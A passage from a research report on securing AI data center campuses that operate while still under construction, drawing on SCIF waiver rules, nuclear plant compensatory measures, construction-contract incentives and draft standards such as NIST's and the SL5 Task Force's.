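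This was a reasonable compromise in 2010 because the older rooms had met the rules of their day and rebuilding all of them at once would have been very expensive. But the exception lasted. In May 2025, 15 years after the directive, ODNI official Tessa Dutko said that older SCIFs had made up half or more of the total "footprint" in the US and worldwide, according to a transcript from NISPPAC (2025), a committee that advises the government on security at its contractors.

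By then the government had tried to set an end date. In January 2025, the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which is part of ODNI, issued a memorandum on older SCIFs. As Dutko described it, these SCIFs could no longer protect secrets adequately unless they met current standards. Agencies had 120 days to report which of their SCIFs fell short, until the end of 2025 to complete a "plan of action and milestones" (POA&M) for each of those, and until the end of 2028 to carry out the plans. They had finished the reporting by the time Dutko spoke.

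The rest was harder. *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), warned that upgrading an old SCIF might cost more than rebuilding it, and that tenants would have to move out during the work. In March 2026, Christopher Stolkey, speaking for industry, told the committee that many companies had no spare secure space to move into and that accreditation could take 12 to 18 months. Government staff had also left, which made the timetable harder to settle, and Stolkey expected the dates for the plans to change (NISPPAC, 2026).

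Less than two months later, NCSC withdrew the planning requirement in a memorandum of May 4, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by the property adviser Cushman & Wakefield. Neither memorandum appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the 2028 deadline was also withdrawn. Cushman & Wakefield concludes that there is no longer a uniform deadline and that individual programs and agencies now set their own timelines. Fisher's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) repeated the 2028 deadline in July, but it deserves less weight on this point because it doesn't mention the May memorandum.

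Under ICD 705, which ODNI includes in its list of directives, an older SCIF may keep operating until it is re-accredited, much as in 2010. Cushman & Wakefield adds that "version 1.5.1" still governs, but that number refers to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's technical specifications, last revised in 2021, rather than to the directive.

These requirements may change soon. ODNI planned to revise all 14 chapters of the specifications, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). NISPPAC minutes (2026) show that industry expected a new version of the 2010 standard in the first quarter of 2026, but it is not clear whether ODNI has issued it. Cushman & Wakefield reports that currently approved SCIFs won't be exempt from future requirements.

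An old SCIF met the full standard when it opened and fell behind as the standard rose, whereas a live AI data hall with a missing alarm has never met its standard. Both are hard to upgrade, though, because they are in daily use. A company with no spare room has to stop work to upgrade its SCIF, and a data hall running models around the clock has the same problem on a larger scale. Crews should therefore finish installing any control that requires an empty hall before the hall opens.

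### Interim measures at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have stricter rules for temporary security. When security equipment fails, the regulation 10 CFR 73.55 requires the plant to use "compensatory measures", such as posting an officer where a fence sensor has stopped working. These measures must protect the plant as well as the equipment did.

This requirement would rule out many improvised arrangements. Suppose a guard walks past each point on a fence every 30 minutes and can see that point for three of those minutes. If someone takes one minute to cross the fence at a random time, the chance that the guard will see any of it is

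(3 + 1) ÷ 30 ≈ 13%

An intruder who has watched the guard's routine could bring the chance of being detected close to zero. The operator would need guards who can see the whole stretch all the time to match a sensor that detects nearly every crossing.

The regulation also sets deadlines for putting the substitute in place, but those deadlines don't limit how long it stays. A separate paragraph requires the plant to track and correct the original failure, so there is at least a record that the sensor is still broken. An AI campus would need both requirements. Without the second, a good substitute could delay the repair because nobody would see it as urgent.

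In February 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered operating plants to adopt "interim compensatory measures", including more patrols, more guard posts, extra barriers and vehicle checks farther from the reactors. These measures compensated for a greater threat rather than for broken equipment. In March 2009, after public consultation, the commission wrote many of the requirements into its permanent rules.

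The interim measures had been in place for seven years when they became permanent. They stayed for a good reason, since the regulator had reviewed them and decided to keep them. Seven years is a long time for interim measures, though, and an AI campus could instead review its own at the end of each construction phase and decide whether to keep them.

Calling a badge rule "temporary" can let it escape a security review, much as the same label delayed an air-permit review in Memphis. In 2024, xAI began running gas turbines at Colossus 1 without air permits, though a permanent power plant would normally need that review before it starts. Local officials cited an exemption for equipment that stays in one place for less than 364 days, but environmental groups said it did not apply. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

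### Putting an end date on every exception

The SCIF rules also contain a remedy. An agency that can't meet a standard needs a waiver, which the rules reserve for exceptional circumstances. The request must identify the unmet standard, the alternatives that proved insufficient, the reason for the waiver and the remaining risk. It must also set out how the agency will reduce that risk in the meantime and when it expects to meet the standard. Dunton recommends a "strict process for exceptions" at data centers but doesn't describe one, and the SCIF waiver requirements would be a good start.

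Here is how it might look for an invented campus, where a live building stands next to a construction site and 300 meters of the fence between them have no alarm:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unmet standard | The security plan requires a working alarm along the whole fence |
| Alternatives considered | A sensor on the temporary fence, which passing trucks kept setting off |
| Reason | Crews are digging a cable trench along the fence line until May |
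| Remaining risk | Someone could reach the live building's cooling yard in about a minute without setting off an alarm |
| Interim measures | Two fixed guard posts, each watching 150 meters at all hours, with lights and a camera trailer |
| Start and expected end | January 1 to June 30 |
| Owner | The operator's perimeter security manager, by name |
| Approver | The AI company's head of security |

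The SCIF waiver list has no entry for an owner, but a campus with many contractors needs to record one. The owner should have the authority and the money to finish the alarm. An owner who lacks either can be blamed for the unfinished alarm but can't get it finished.

The manager responsible for opening a campus building on time should not approve its security exceptions. Under ICD 705, the official who accredits a SCIF can similarly request a waiver, but only the head of the agency or one other named senior official can grant it. ICD 705 also requires agencies to report every approved waiver to NCSC within 30 days. A campus could keep its own central list of exceptions, so that someone notices when one building has 15 minor ones open.

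A waiver also gives an agency a reason to fix the problem. Other agencies normally have to accept a SCIF that one agency has approved, but they can refuse one that falls short of the standard under a waiver. An AI company could create a similar incentive by keeping its most valuable models out of any building with a serious open exception. The 2010 standard similarly limits "temporary secure working areas", where staff may handle secrets for less than 40 hours a month but may not store them.

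A waiver's end date is only an expectation, because nothing in the 2010 standard makes the waiver lapse when the date passes. Plans with dates can also drag on. Jeff Spinnanger, a Defense Department official, warned the advisory committee in 2025 against leaving information security to "a POAM [plan of action and milestones] that never ends".

The operator could make security exceptions expire automatically, but it would need a penalty that people believe it will enforce. Few managers would shut down a live building because a fence alarm is late. Smaller penalties are more realistic, such as holding back part of the contractor's final payment, refusing to open the next building until the alarm works, or requiring a more senior person to sign each extension.

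Extending a temporary security measure should be a new decision about risk. In GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, says that an agency that misses a deadline should explain why, what risk it accepted, who accepted it and how it will recover. Baidwan was talking about government computer systems, but the same questions apply to physical measures such as a temporary fence.

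Suppose the trench on the invented campus runs two months late. At $50 an hour each, the two guard posts cost $2,400 a day, or about $430,000 by June 30. Extending them to August 31 would add about $150,000, which the approver can compare with the price of paying the trench crew to work weekends. The approver should also ask whether the guards have been at their posts at all hours, since the case for the exception depends on them.

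The guards should stay until the alarm has passed its acceptance tests. Then the owner can end the guard contract, cancel the guards' badges, return the camera trailer and close the entry on the list. If the next building needs guards along its fence, the owner should add a new entry with a new end date.

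## Does schedule pressure weaken security reviews?

Schedule pressure probably does weaken security reviews, although nobody seems to have measured it. Delay at a large AI building is very expensive, contracts pass part of that cost to the builders, and security professionals report that owners cut security late in projects. But most of these reports concern budgets and equipment, not reviews, and many come from people who sell security. There is also some evidence that data center owners cut security less often than owners of other buildings do.

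### What a two-week delay costs

The cost depends on who is waiting. A developer that rents out a building without chips loses rent. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, puts the lease of a 100-megawatt building in Ellendale, North Dakota, at about $3 billion over 15 years. That is $2 million per megawatt per year, so a two-week delay costs

$2 million × 100 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $7.7 million

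ThinkSet Magazine's *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026), published by the consultancy BRG, gives a delay cost of up to $14.2 million a month, or about $6.5 million for two weeks. It doesn't give the size of the data center.

CoreWeave, the tenant at Ellendale, has more to lose because it fills buildings with chips and rents out the computing. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, assume a rental price of $12 million per megawatt per year, which they consider conservative. At that price, two weeks' rent on 100 megawatts comes to about $46 million. They expect SpaceX to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt per year for large amounts of computing at three to five months' notice. At those prices, the same two weeks would come to between $115 million and $190 million.

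To compare these sums with a security budget, we need the cost of the building without its chips. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by a law firm, puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of a data center's capital cost. For an Abilene building, which costs an estimated $3.9 billion with chips, that would be $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. The table assumes $1.5 billion and uses the shares that Dunton gives for physical security:

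| Security's share of build cost | Security budget | Two weeks' rent ($7.7 million) | Two weeks' computing revenue ($46 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (older rule, low end) | $15 million | 51% of the budget | 3.1 times the budget |
| 1.5% (older rule, high end) | $22.5 million | 34% | 2.0 times |
| 5% (upper end today) | $75 million | 10% | 0.6 times |

Dunton adds that major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1%. Under the older rule, two weeks of lost computing revenue would be two or three times the cost of all the fences, doors, cameras and alarms. A manager under pressure might agree to buy better cameras but refuse to wait two weeks for someone to test them.

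These figures assume that the whole building would have been rented and working from the first day, and that the revenue is lost rather than postponed. Rent is often only postponed. When a late building forced CoreWeave to cut its revenue forecast in 2025, the customer agreed to change the contract so that CoreWeave would still earn the full amount, according to Bisnow. Lost computing time is harder to recover because the chips age while they sit unused.

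A delay can still be worth its cost. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost the AI company $5 billion. A review that delays the opening by two weeks, at a cost of $46 million, pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by about 0.9 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible for the first building of a new design, but much less so for the eighth copy of a design that has passed review seven times.

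### How contracts pass the pressure down

Data center contracts penalize delay. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), a law firm's guide to renting data center space, describes credits that grow in steps and a right to cancel as common remedies for a missed ready-for-service date.

A lease for another Ellendale building, which Applied Digital published with its *Form 8-K/A* (2025), includes both rent credits for delay and a right to cancel. The building has six data halls of 25 megawatts, each with its own target date. If a hall is late, the tenant, CoreWeave, gets nothing during an initial grace period. After that, it earns a credit against future rent for each day of delay, with separate rates for three successive periods. Applied Digital withheld the rates and the number of days, but the rates presumably rise. If the delay runs past a final date, CoreWeave may cancel the lease.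 Under the two earlier Ellendale leases, it could do so without paying a fee.

The threat of cancellation is credible. DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) reports that in several cases that year, tenants used termination rights or withdrew from major leases, leaving developers with empty buildings. It doesn't mention how many of them left because of delays.

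Investors add to the pressure. Storms stopped crews from pouring concrete for about 60 days at a site in Denton, Texas, and CoreWeave postponed completion of its 260-megawatt cluster there by several months. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) links the delay to a $33 billion fall in the company's value, though a fall that large probably had other causes too.

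Developers pass some of the risk of delay to their contractors through liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for each day or milestone missed. *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor* (Adra, Geyer and Dahl, 2026) reports that developers now require compressed schedules with little or no "float", the spare time that absorbs small delays. Project teams often respond with overtime, double shifts and several trades working in the same space. All three make it harder for an inspector to see who did what.

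Developers can't pass all of this pressure on to contractors, because contractors have bargaining power too. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating Contractual Considerations in the AI Data Center Construction Boom* (2025), builders and suppliers often resist liquidated damages. Developers also buy much of the critical equipment themselves, so a contractor doesn't pay when a transformer the developer ordered arrives late.

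Contracts can encourage caution when contractors work beside a live data hall. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that owners may try to make contractors pay for outages their work causes. That risk gives a contractor good reason to check twice before switching off a panel, but no similar reason to worry about a stolen badge.

The Ellendale lease is stricter about lateness than about weak security. An outside firm must certify that the power and cooling have passed level 5 of commissioning, and once the delay is long enough, each late day earns a credit. The developer has until six months after the first hall opens to obtain its security certifications. If it misses that deadline, the published text gives CoreWeave only the general remedies for a breach, which begin with a written notice and time to fix the problem.

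The halls may still have security in place when they open. The developer must provide guards, key cards and video surveillance during the lease, and the conditions for delivering a hall, which it withheld, may include tests of these systems. Some security audits also examine how well controls have worked over several months, so no building could pass them on its opening day. Still, CoreWeave could run customers' models in the first hall for half a year before an outside auditor certifies the building's security.

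### Who can stop an opening?

A security review can delay different work at each stage of a project. During design, it can delay the foundations if a wall or loading dock has to move. During the fit-out, it can stop a crew from closing a ceiling until an inspector has seen the cables above it. Just before handover, a failed test can delay the ready-for-service date.

Even after handover, the AI company can keep its weights out of the hall and run less sensitive work there in the meantime. The developer isn't late, so it owes no credits. This is often the cheapest point to stop, but the builders have finished by then, so any repair means bringing them back.

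When the developer, operator and AI company are separate firms, each can stop a different step:

| Firm | What it can stop | What two weeks' delay costs it | What it loses if someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Handover of the hall | About $7.7 million in rent, mostly postponed, plus any credits | Probably little directly |
| Operator that rents out computing | Customers' work in the hall | About $46 million in revenue, some of it postponed | Customers and reputation |
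| AI company | Loading its own weights | Computing it needs and may already be paying for | Most of the value of the model |

The developer bears a cost for each day of delay but would bear little of the cost of a theft. Under the Ellendale lease, neither side is ever liable for "consequential damages", which include lost profit and lost business. Most of the harm from stolen weights would probably count as consequential damages. Customers that install their own computers in CoreWeave's halls get no greater rights against the developer than CoreWeave has. An AI company that only rents computing time from CoreWeave may have no contract with the developer at all.

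The Denton site has the same three layers: Core Scientific owns and operates it, CoreWeave provides the computing, and OpenAI uses that computing. If OpenAI's security team found a faulty door there, it would presumably have to ask CoreWeave to ask Core Scientific to fix it.

The lease may also discourage the tenant from asking for more time. It refers to "Tenant Delay", but Applied Digital withheld the term's definition. Such clauses usually extend the developer's deadline when the tenant causes the delay. If this one does, the tenant could lose part of its late-delivery credits by stopping work for an extra security inspection.

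A company that owns the building, the chips and the model suffers the losses from both delay and theft, so one executive can weigh them against each other. But nobody outside the company can object if that executive gets it wrong. A city building official can refuse to let people occupy a building with blocked fire exits but normally has no say over how the company protects model weights.

Customers can also threaten to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic could therefore leave over poor security without proving a breach of contract, but it would need to find computing elsewhere. Troutman Pepper Locke put the vacancy rate in existing North American data centers at 2.3% in mid-2025, with tenants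 already signed up for 73% of new construction. A customer that rejects a hall over its alarms may wait a long time for another.

### Do reviews actually suffer?

Dunton gives the most direct testimony, reporting that owners often cut security first when money is tight. Late in a project, they look for savings through a process called value engineering, and may replace the planned camera or gate with a cheaper one. The substitute can meet its own specification but still not work with the rest of the system. Dunton observes that such cuts tend to lead to retrofits later.

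This evidence is about budgets, and buying cheaper cameras doesn't mean anyone skipped a test. Dunton's remark that installers have days rather than weeks to get their systems running is more relevant to reviews, because there is less time to find mistakes. But Dunton doesn't say how many sites this affects or compare them with slower projects.

In the TechRadar opinion piece *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes*, the chief executive of Acre Security, a security supplier, calls physical protection the easiest thing to postpone under deadline pressure. The executive warns that private developers not bound by a mandate could reduce it during purchasing, with "no compliance flag" to alert anyone, but gives no example of a developer that did so.

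In *The Cost of Adding Security Too Late in Data Center Design*, Bekisz (2025) draws on experience with several projects that had to make large changes because security was brought in late. Moving a loading dock or adding protection against vehicles can mean redesigning the structure and getting new permits. An owner who knows that a late review may force a redesign has a reason to avoid the review, but the owners in these projects seem to have accepted the redesigns and delays.

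All three writers have something to sell. Dunton is a managing partner at a security firm, and Bekisz's firm offers the early advice that the article recommends. They may still be right, and people who work on these projects are among the few who could know. But the writers have more reason to publish stories of neglect than of reviews that went well.

No one appears to have published an account of someone shortening a security review at an AI campus to meet a deadline. The electrician who told TIME about lower standards of work at Abilene was talking about construction, not security reviews. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that reviews are sound, since owners don't publish failed tests.

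### Audits and repeated designs

Dunton also provides the best evidence on the other side, reporting that data center owners cut security less often than owners in other industries because doing so can cause trouble with auditors and customers. Dunton gives no figures for this either, but the claim deserves some extra weight because a security consultant gains nothing by making it.

Security's share of the budget also seems to have grown. Dunton calls the 1% to 1.5% rule outdated and reports that many projects now need more. Part of the increase comes from the difficulty of building beside live halls, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean better protection.

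Dunton's point about audits and the warning from Acre Security's chief executive seem to conflict, possibly because they apply to different buildings. A developer that rents to large technology companies usually needs security certifications, whereas a company building for itself may face no outside audit. The prospect of an audit six months after opening can discourage an owner from leaving out cameras altogether, but the audit comes too late to prevent a rushed handover.

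Building the same design repeatedly can make later reviews faster without weakening them. The eight buildings at Abilene are similar, so a reviewer who has approved the first layout can concentrate on what changed in the others. For example, if the first design review takes six weeks and each of the next seven takes one, the total is 13 weeks instead of 48. The reviewer may also get better at reviewing the design with each building.

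Copying can also spread mistakes. Dunton describes specifications reused from older data centers or other industries that call for cameras mounted 18 feet high to recognize faces and license-plate cameras at angles that can't work. A shorter review is therefore reasonable for a design that has been tested in use, but not for the installation, because a different technician may have wired each building and a supplier may have substituted a part.

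Some delays also give reviewers extra time. If a hall is waiting for its power connection, two weeks of security testing won't delay the opening. The pressure is worst when security is the only thing left, which can easily happen because crews can't test door alarms until the doors are installed.

### What schedule pressure does to construction work

Nepal, Park and Son (2006) studied ordinary construction in *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance*. They gave questionnaires to 194 managers, engineers and supervisors at 38 building sites in Singapore, and 102 people replied, including at least one from every site. Respondents rated the schedule pressure they worked under and the quality of the work, which the researchers defined as following the plans and codes and needing no redoing.

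About four in five respondents reported high or very high pressure. On a scale from 1 to 5, average quality was 3.64 under normal pressure and 3.15 under very high pressure, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. But if pressure had no effect, differences like those in the survey would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers accepted anything below 10%, while many studies require less than 5%. The reported percentages also imply that the two averages come from only about 17 and 20 people.

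Most respondents who worked under high pressure agreed that it leads to more defects and more work done in the wrong order, but many disagreed that workers cut corners. If they are right, a rushed data hall is more likely to have mistakes than deliberate shortcuts. For example, one crew might close a ceiling before the inspector has checked the cables because the next crew is waiting.

The survey can't show that pressure caused the poorer work, because poor work can also put a project behind schedule and create the pressure. The same people rated both the pressure and the work, and someone having a miserable time on a site may rate everything badly. The researchers didn't study security, or even safety.

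Other research has similar limits. *Construction Quality Under Pressure* (Niroula, 2026) notes that studies of compressed schedules and quality rely largely on surveys, and that hidden defects are less well documented than collapses. Most security faults are hidden defects. *Schedule Compression Impact on Construction Project Safety* (2015) describes earlier work by Thomas in which productivity began to fall after three straight weeks of overtime. ThinkSet Magazine calls seven-day workweeks common at large data center projects, so the people testing alarms may be tired before they start.

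Nepal and colleagues also found support for the idea that some pressure helps, because people work less efficiently when nothing is urgent. A firm date can help security by forcing a contractor to finish an alarm that might otherwise stay unfinished for months, but only if the alarm has to work before the hall can open.

### Which remedies would help?

Involving security staff early is the easiest remedy to justify. Moving a loading dock on a drawing takes an engineer a few hours, while moving it after the concrete has set could take weeks. Bekisz and Dunton both recommend early involvement, and their commercial interest matters little here because the reasoning is easy to check. Even with a good design, though, a deadline can still weaken the final tests.

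For the final tests, the parties agree on fixed stop conditions before work starts. These are faults that will keep a hall closed, such as an outer door without a working alarm or a construction badge that still opens the hall. Agreeing on them is much easier a year ahead than the night before an opening. The list should be short, because people will learn to ignore it if it stops every opening over a minor fault such as a missing sign.

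The list would work best in the lease, as part of the conditions for delivering a hall. A broken alarm would then make the developer late, just as a broken chiller would, and the same credits would apply. Developers will probably ask for more rent or later dates in return. The tenant could still waive a condition when it urgently needs computing capacity, so any waiver that affects the AI company's models should require that company's agreement.

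An independent reviewer should not report to the project manager or earn a bonus for opening on time. The Ellendale lease already uses an outside firm to certify power and cooling, and a security reviewer could work the same way. Ten specialists working for eight weeks at $200 an hour would cost $640,000, about 8% of two weeks' rent. The AI company should choose and pay them, since a firm that depends on the developer for its next job may hesitate to fail a hall. The company also needs a contractual right to send them in.

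Dunton recommends basing acceptance on the system's performance in witnessed tests rather than on its installation. But damages for delay can exceed the payment that depends on passing. Suppose an owner holds back 10% of a $20 million security contract until the system passes. If the contractor also owes damages equal to the building's rent, about $550,000 a day, four days of delay would cost it more than the $2 million withheld. The contractor would lose less by opening with a faulty alarm and fixing it later. The owner can avoid this by continuing to charge delay damages until the security tests have passed.

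Bracewell (2026), a law firm, argues that incentives generally work better than penalties because contractors then assign people early to reach a milestone. The firm mentions milestones for power, testing and operational readiness but not for security. An owner could add a bonus for passing the security tests on the first attempt, with the AI company's own witness present so that the contractor isn't tempted to hide a failure.

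All of this is easier if the schedule has time for a failed test. Adra and colleagues advise building reasonable allowances into key milestones instead of planning for the earliest possible finish. For security, that could mean reserving two weeks for testing that no other trade may use. They also suggest requiring a written directive before a contractor receives extra pay for speeding up. If the directive has to list any security test that will be shortened, the AI company can see the change before it loads its model weights.

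## What do current standards require of a campus that is live and still being built?

Outside classified facilities and nuclear plants, no published standard or law appears to set specific security rules for running computers next to a construction site. The closest documents are mostly drafts or voluntary guidance. The few binding rules cover either the running data center or the construction site, and none deals with the boundary between them.

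### NIST's draft and the part still missing

NIST published a draft on AI data centers on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these sites with scientific supercomputers, whose security NIST had already studied, and lists the main threats. It covers only the computing environment, meaning the computers, storage, network and management software. It leaves the site perimeter, the buildings, operational technology (OT), the supply chain and personnel to "a correlative initiative".

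Most of the risks between a construction zone and a live hall fall under that initiative. The wording could also mislead, because Guo and Tomlinson later use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to follow NIST's recommendations on AI data centers even if its perimeter fence had a hole in it.

The draft is not binding on private companies, at least for now. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, says that earlier NIST publications became binding on government contractors through procurement rules, and that this one could too. The alert also says that the draft makes security a shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, but puts most of the emphasis on operators. On a campus like Abilene, Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle runs the computers, so the two would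 first have to agree on which of them counts as the operator.

NIST doesn't appear to have published anything from the related initiative yet. The clearest sign of progress is an online workshop on July 22 and 23. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) lists facility construction, OT and personnel security among its topics. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), Tomlinson gave a talk on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on AI, and chaired a session on OT, construction and physical security. So the people writing the standards know that construction matters. But the agenda contains only titles, and CAISI's framework doesn't seem to be public, so a company planning a campus today can't build to it.

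### The SL5 draft

The strictest draft standard is voluntary and comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The draft was still at version 0.1 after a June 4 update, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The contributors named so far include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chief of a data center operator, but nobody from a construction firm.

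The draft by Thiergart and colleagues divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened space, modeled on a SCIF, where staff may store or process protected information. Any system with a network path to that information must be in one. A Black Zone is anywhere without such a path. An unfinished hall where electricians are still working would therefore be a Black Zone, the same as an empty office, as long as nobody had connected its network. The draft also calls for layers of security around each Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, but on a phased campus the area on one side may be a building site.

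Several of the rules would be much harder to follow with contractors next door:

| Draft rule for a Red Zone | What it would mean beside a construction zone |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form a barrier without gaps, including where pipes and cables pass through | Crews finish the wall to the next hall before the first one opens, and every later pipe through it needs a new inspection |
| Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with two interlocking doors | Up to 500 racks have to pass through one, unless they go in before the hall becomes a Red Zone |
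| No wireless devices | Contractors leave phones, radios and wireless test equipment outside |
| Guards respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside locked containers | Guards need a route that construction traffic can't block |
| Traffic from systems that hold weights leaves the zone only through hardened, alarmed conduit | Crews keep excavators well away from the conduit between buildings |

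The personnel rules would probably cost the most. Only staff with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort. One of them must continuously escort anyone else who enters, including vendors and staff one level down, and two authorized people must be present at all times. To reach the highest level, staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's and are interviewed. The company rescreens them every 13 months.

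In the earlier example, 120 construction workers split into 40 crews in different rooms needed 40 escorts per shift. Under the draft, all 40 escorts would need the top clearance, and if the two-person rule applied separately in each room, the site would need 80. This clearance is meant for the people who look after the weights themselves, so some of a company's most trusted staff would spend their days escorting construction workers.

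The need for escorts wouldn't end with construction either. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at the largest AI sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, and many of the technicians who replace it will work for vendors.

Read literally, the two-person rule also requires two cleared people in every Red Zone day and night. That is 336 hours of work a week, which would take more than eight people working 40 hours each. If each of Abilene's 32 halls were a separate zone, the campus would need about 270 people just for this, compared with about 70 if each building were one zone. The rule may only mean that nobody can be in a Red Zone alone, in which case an empty hall would need no one.

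The draft is least complete on the points a phased campus needs most. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share, or whether systems holding weights need their own rack, room or building. They also ask whether letting a company certify its own facility, as the draft does, is meaningful. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists all three questions.

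Companies can also choose which of the SCIF construction rules to apply, depending on whether they worry only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage. A company worried only about theft could leave out the rules against sabotage, which is one of the easier attacks for someone on a construction crew. An early online version of the *SL5 Control Catalog* offered "Distrust Construction Firms" as an optional assumption that would add controls. The March draft has no section of that name.

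### Standards still in preparation

The Task Force is also adapting ICD 705, the SCIF directive, for AI data centers, under the name AI705. According to the title of a talk at the NIST workshop, AI705 covers secure work areas and protection against signals that leak from equipment. It could answer some of the open questions about shared utilities, but it doesn't appear to be finished. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, is recruiting people to help research and publish AI705, and to test components at a prototype SL5 data center that the Task Force plans to build with AI companies.

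RAND presented an SL3 standard at the same workshop but doesn't seem to have published it. It may be more useful to most campuses than an SL5 standard, because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. When it is published, one of the first things to check is whether its definition of "insiders" includes a subcontractor's electrician.

RAND has published a design for secure inference centers, but it avoids the problem of a mixed site. RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, give more detail on what seems to be the same approach. They began with the steps the center has to perform and removed everything else. The resulting site has few people, few deliveries and no networking, and its users accept delays and interruptions. They see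 "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data center. A campus with thousands of builders and daily deliveries is close to the opposite of their design, so a secure center of this kind would probably need its own site or have to wait until construction ended.

The industry's own guidance is much looser. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, from July 2026, sets out 12 principles in eight pages. It often uses "shall" and "must", but it is a non-binding reference guide. The first principle is that security staff should take part before a company buys land or signs a lease, and should consider what is next to the site now and what might be there later. On a phased campus, the future neighbor is usually the owner's next building. Another principle is that owners should plan for growth "without compromising baseline security", but the document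 doesn't define the baseline. More detailed best practices are due later.

In the meantime, companies can use general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used standards were not written for AI training, so operators must either treat their sites as ordinary data centers or improvise. The foundation studied only data centers with one owner and one tenant, whereas at Abilene several companies would each be improvising.

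### What AI companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Four of them matter most here because their companies use or own large campuses. In their 2025 versions:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives physical and data center security as an example of one layer of protection.
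- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale, which rise as models become more capable.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework promises security good enough to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) required the company to document how its models would meet the same security criteria in a partner's data center.

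None of these appears to mention construction. Anthropic's promise is the most relevant, because the company runs models on campuses that Amazon and SpaceXAI own and are still building. But Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the promise may no longer apply in that form.

A security target defined by which attackers a company must stop covers construction indirectly. If a company says that no criminal gang can steal its weights, the claim fails if a gang steals them after getting in with a plumber's badge. Outsiders can't check such a claim, though, because photographs could show whether a wall exists but not whether a gang could get past it.

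### What the law requires

The closest binding rules in the EU, the UK and California are these:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it cover construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Not specifically |
| EU regulation 2024/2690, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Companies that provide data center services in the EU | Security perimeters, entry controls and monitoring for unauthorized access | Not specifically |
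| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A published framework that includes protection of unreleased weights, which the developer must follow | Not specifically |
| UK Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 | The main contractor | Steps to keep unauthorized people off the building site | Yes, for safety |

The EU's AI Act may apply most widely because it covers a model's infrastructure wherever that is. If OpenAI offers a model in Europe that runs in Abilene, Texas, it arguably has to protect the buildings there adequately. The meaning of "adequate" has not been tested for a construction gate. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, under which they should limit physical access to data centers to people who need it and inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. These measures would be a reasonable starting point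 for a live hall next to a building site.

The UK regulations cover the construction period, but they are meant to keep the public away from cranes and open trenches, while an AI company needs to keep people on the building site out of the data hall next door. A UK bill introduced in November 2025 extends cybersecurity regulation to large data centers, but it mainly covers the service they provide once they are running.

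SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. At the rental price used earlier, a 100-megawatt building earns $3.3 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation equals about seven hours of revenue. A company worried only about fines would have little reason to delay an opening.

No general US federal law appears to cover a campus that is live and still being built. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes current rules as a mix of state and sector-specific regulations and calls a federal framework urgent. Some commercial operators must follow strict rules when they do government work. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reports that CoreWeave will run its computing platform in SCIF-accredited data centers for US defense and intelligence agencies. The same company could therefore have to follow detailed facility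 rules in one building and almost none in another.

### Can a company activate SL5 in six months?

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. But Thiergart and colleagues also say companies must plan facilities and hardware years ahead.

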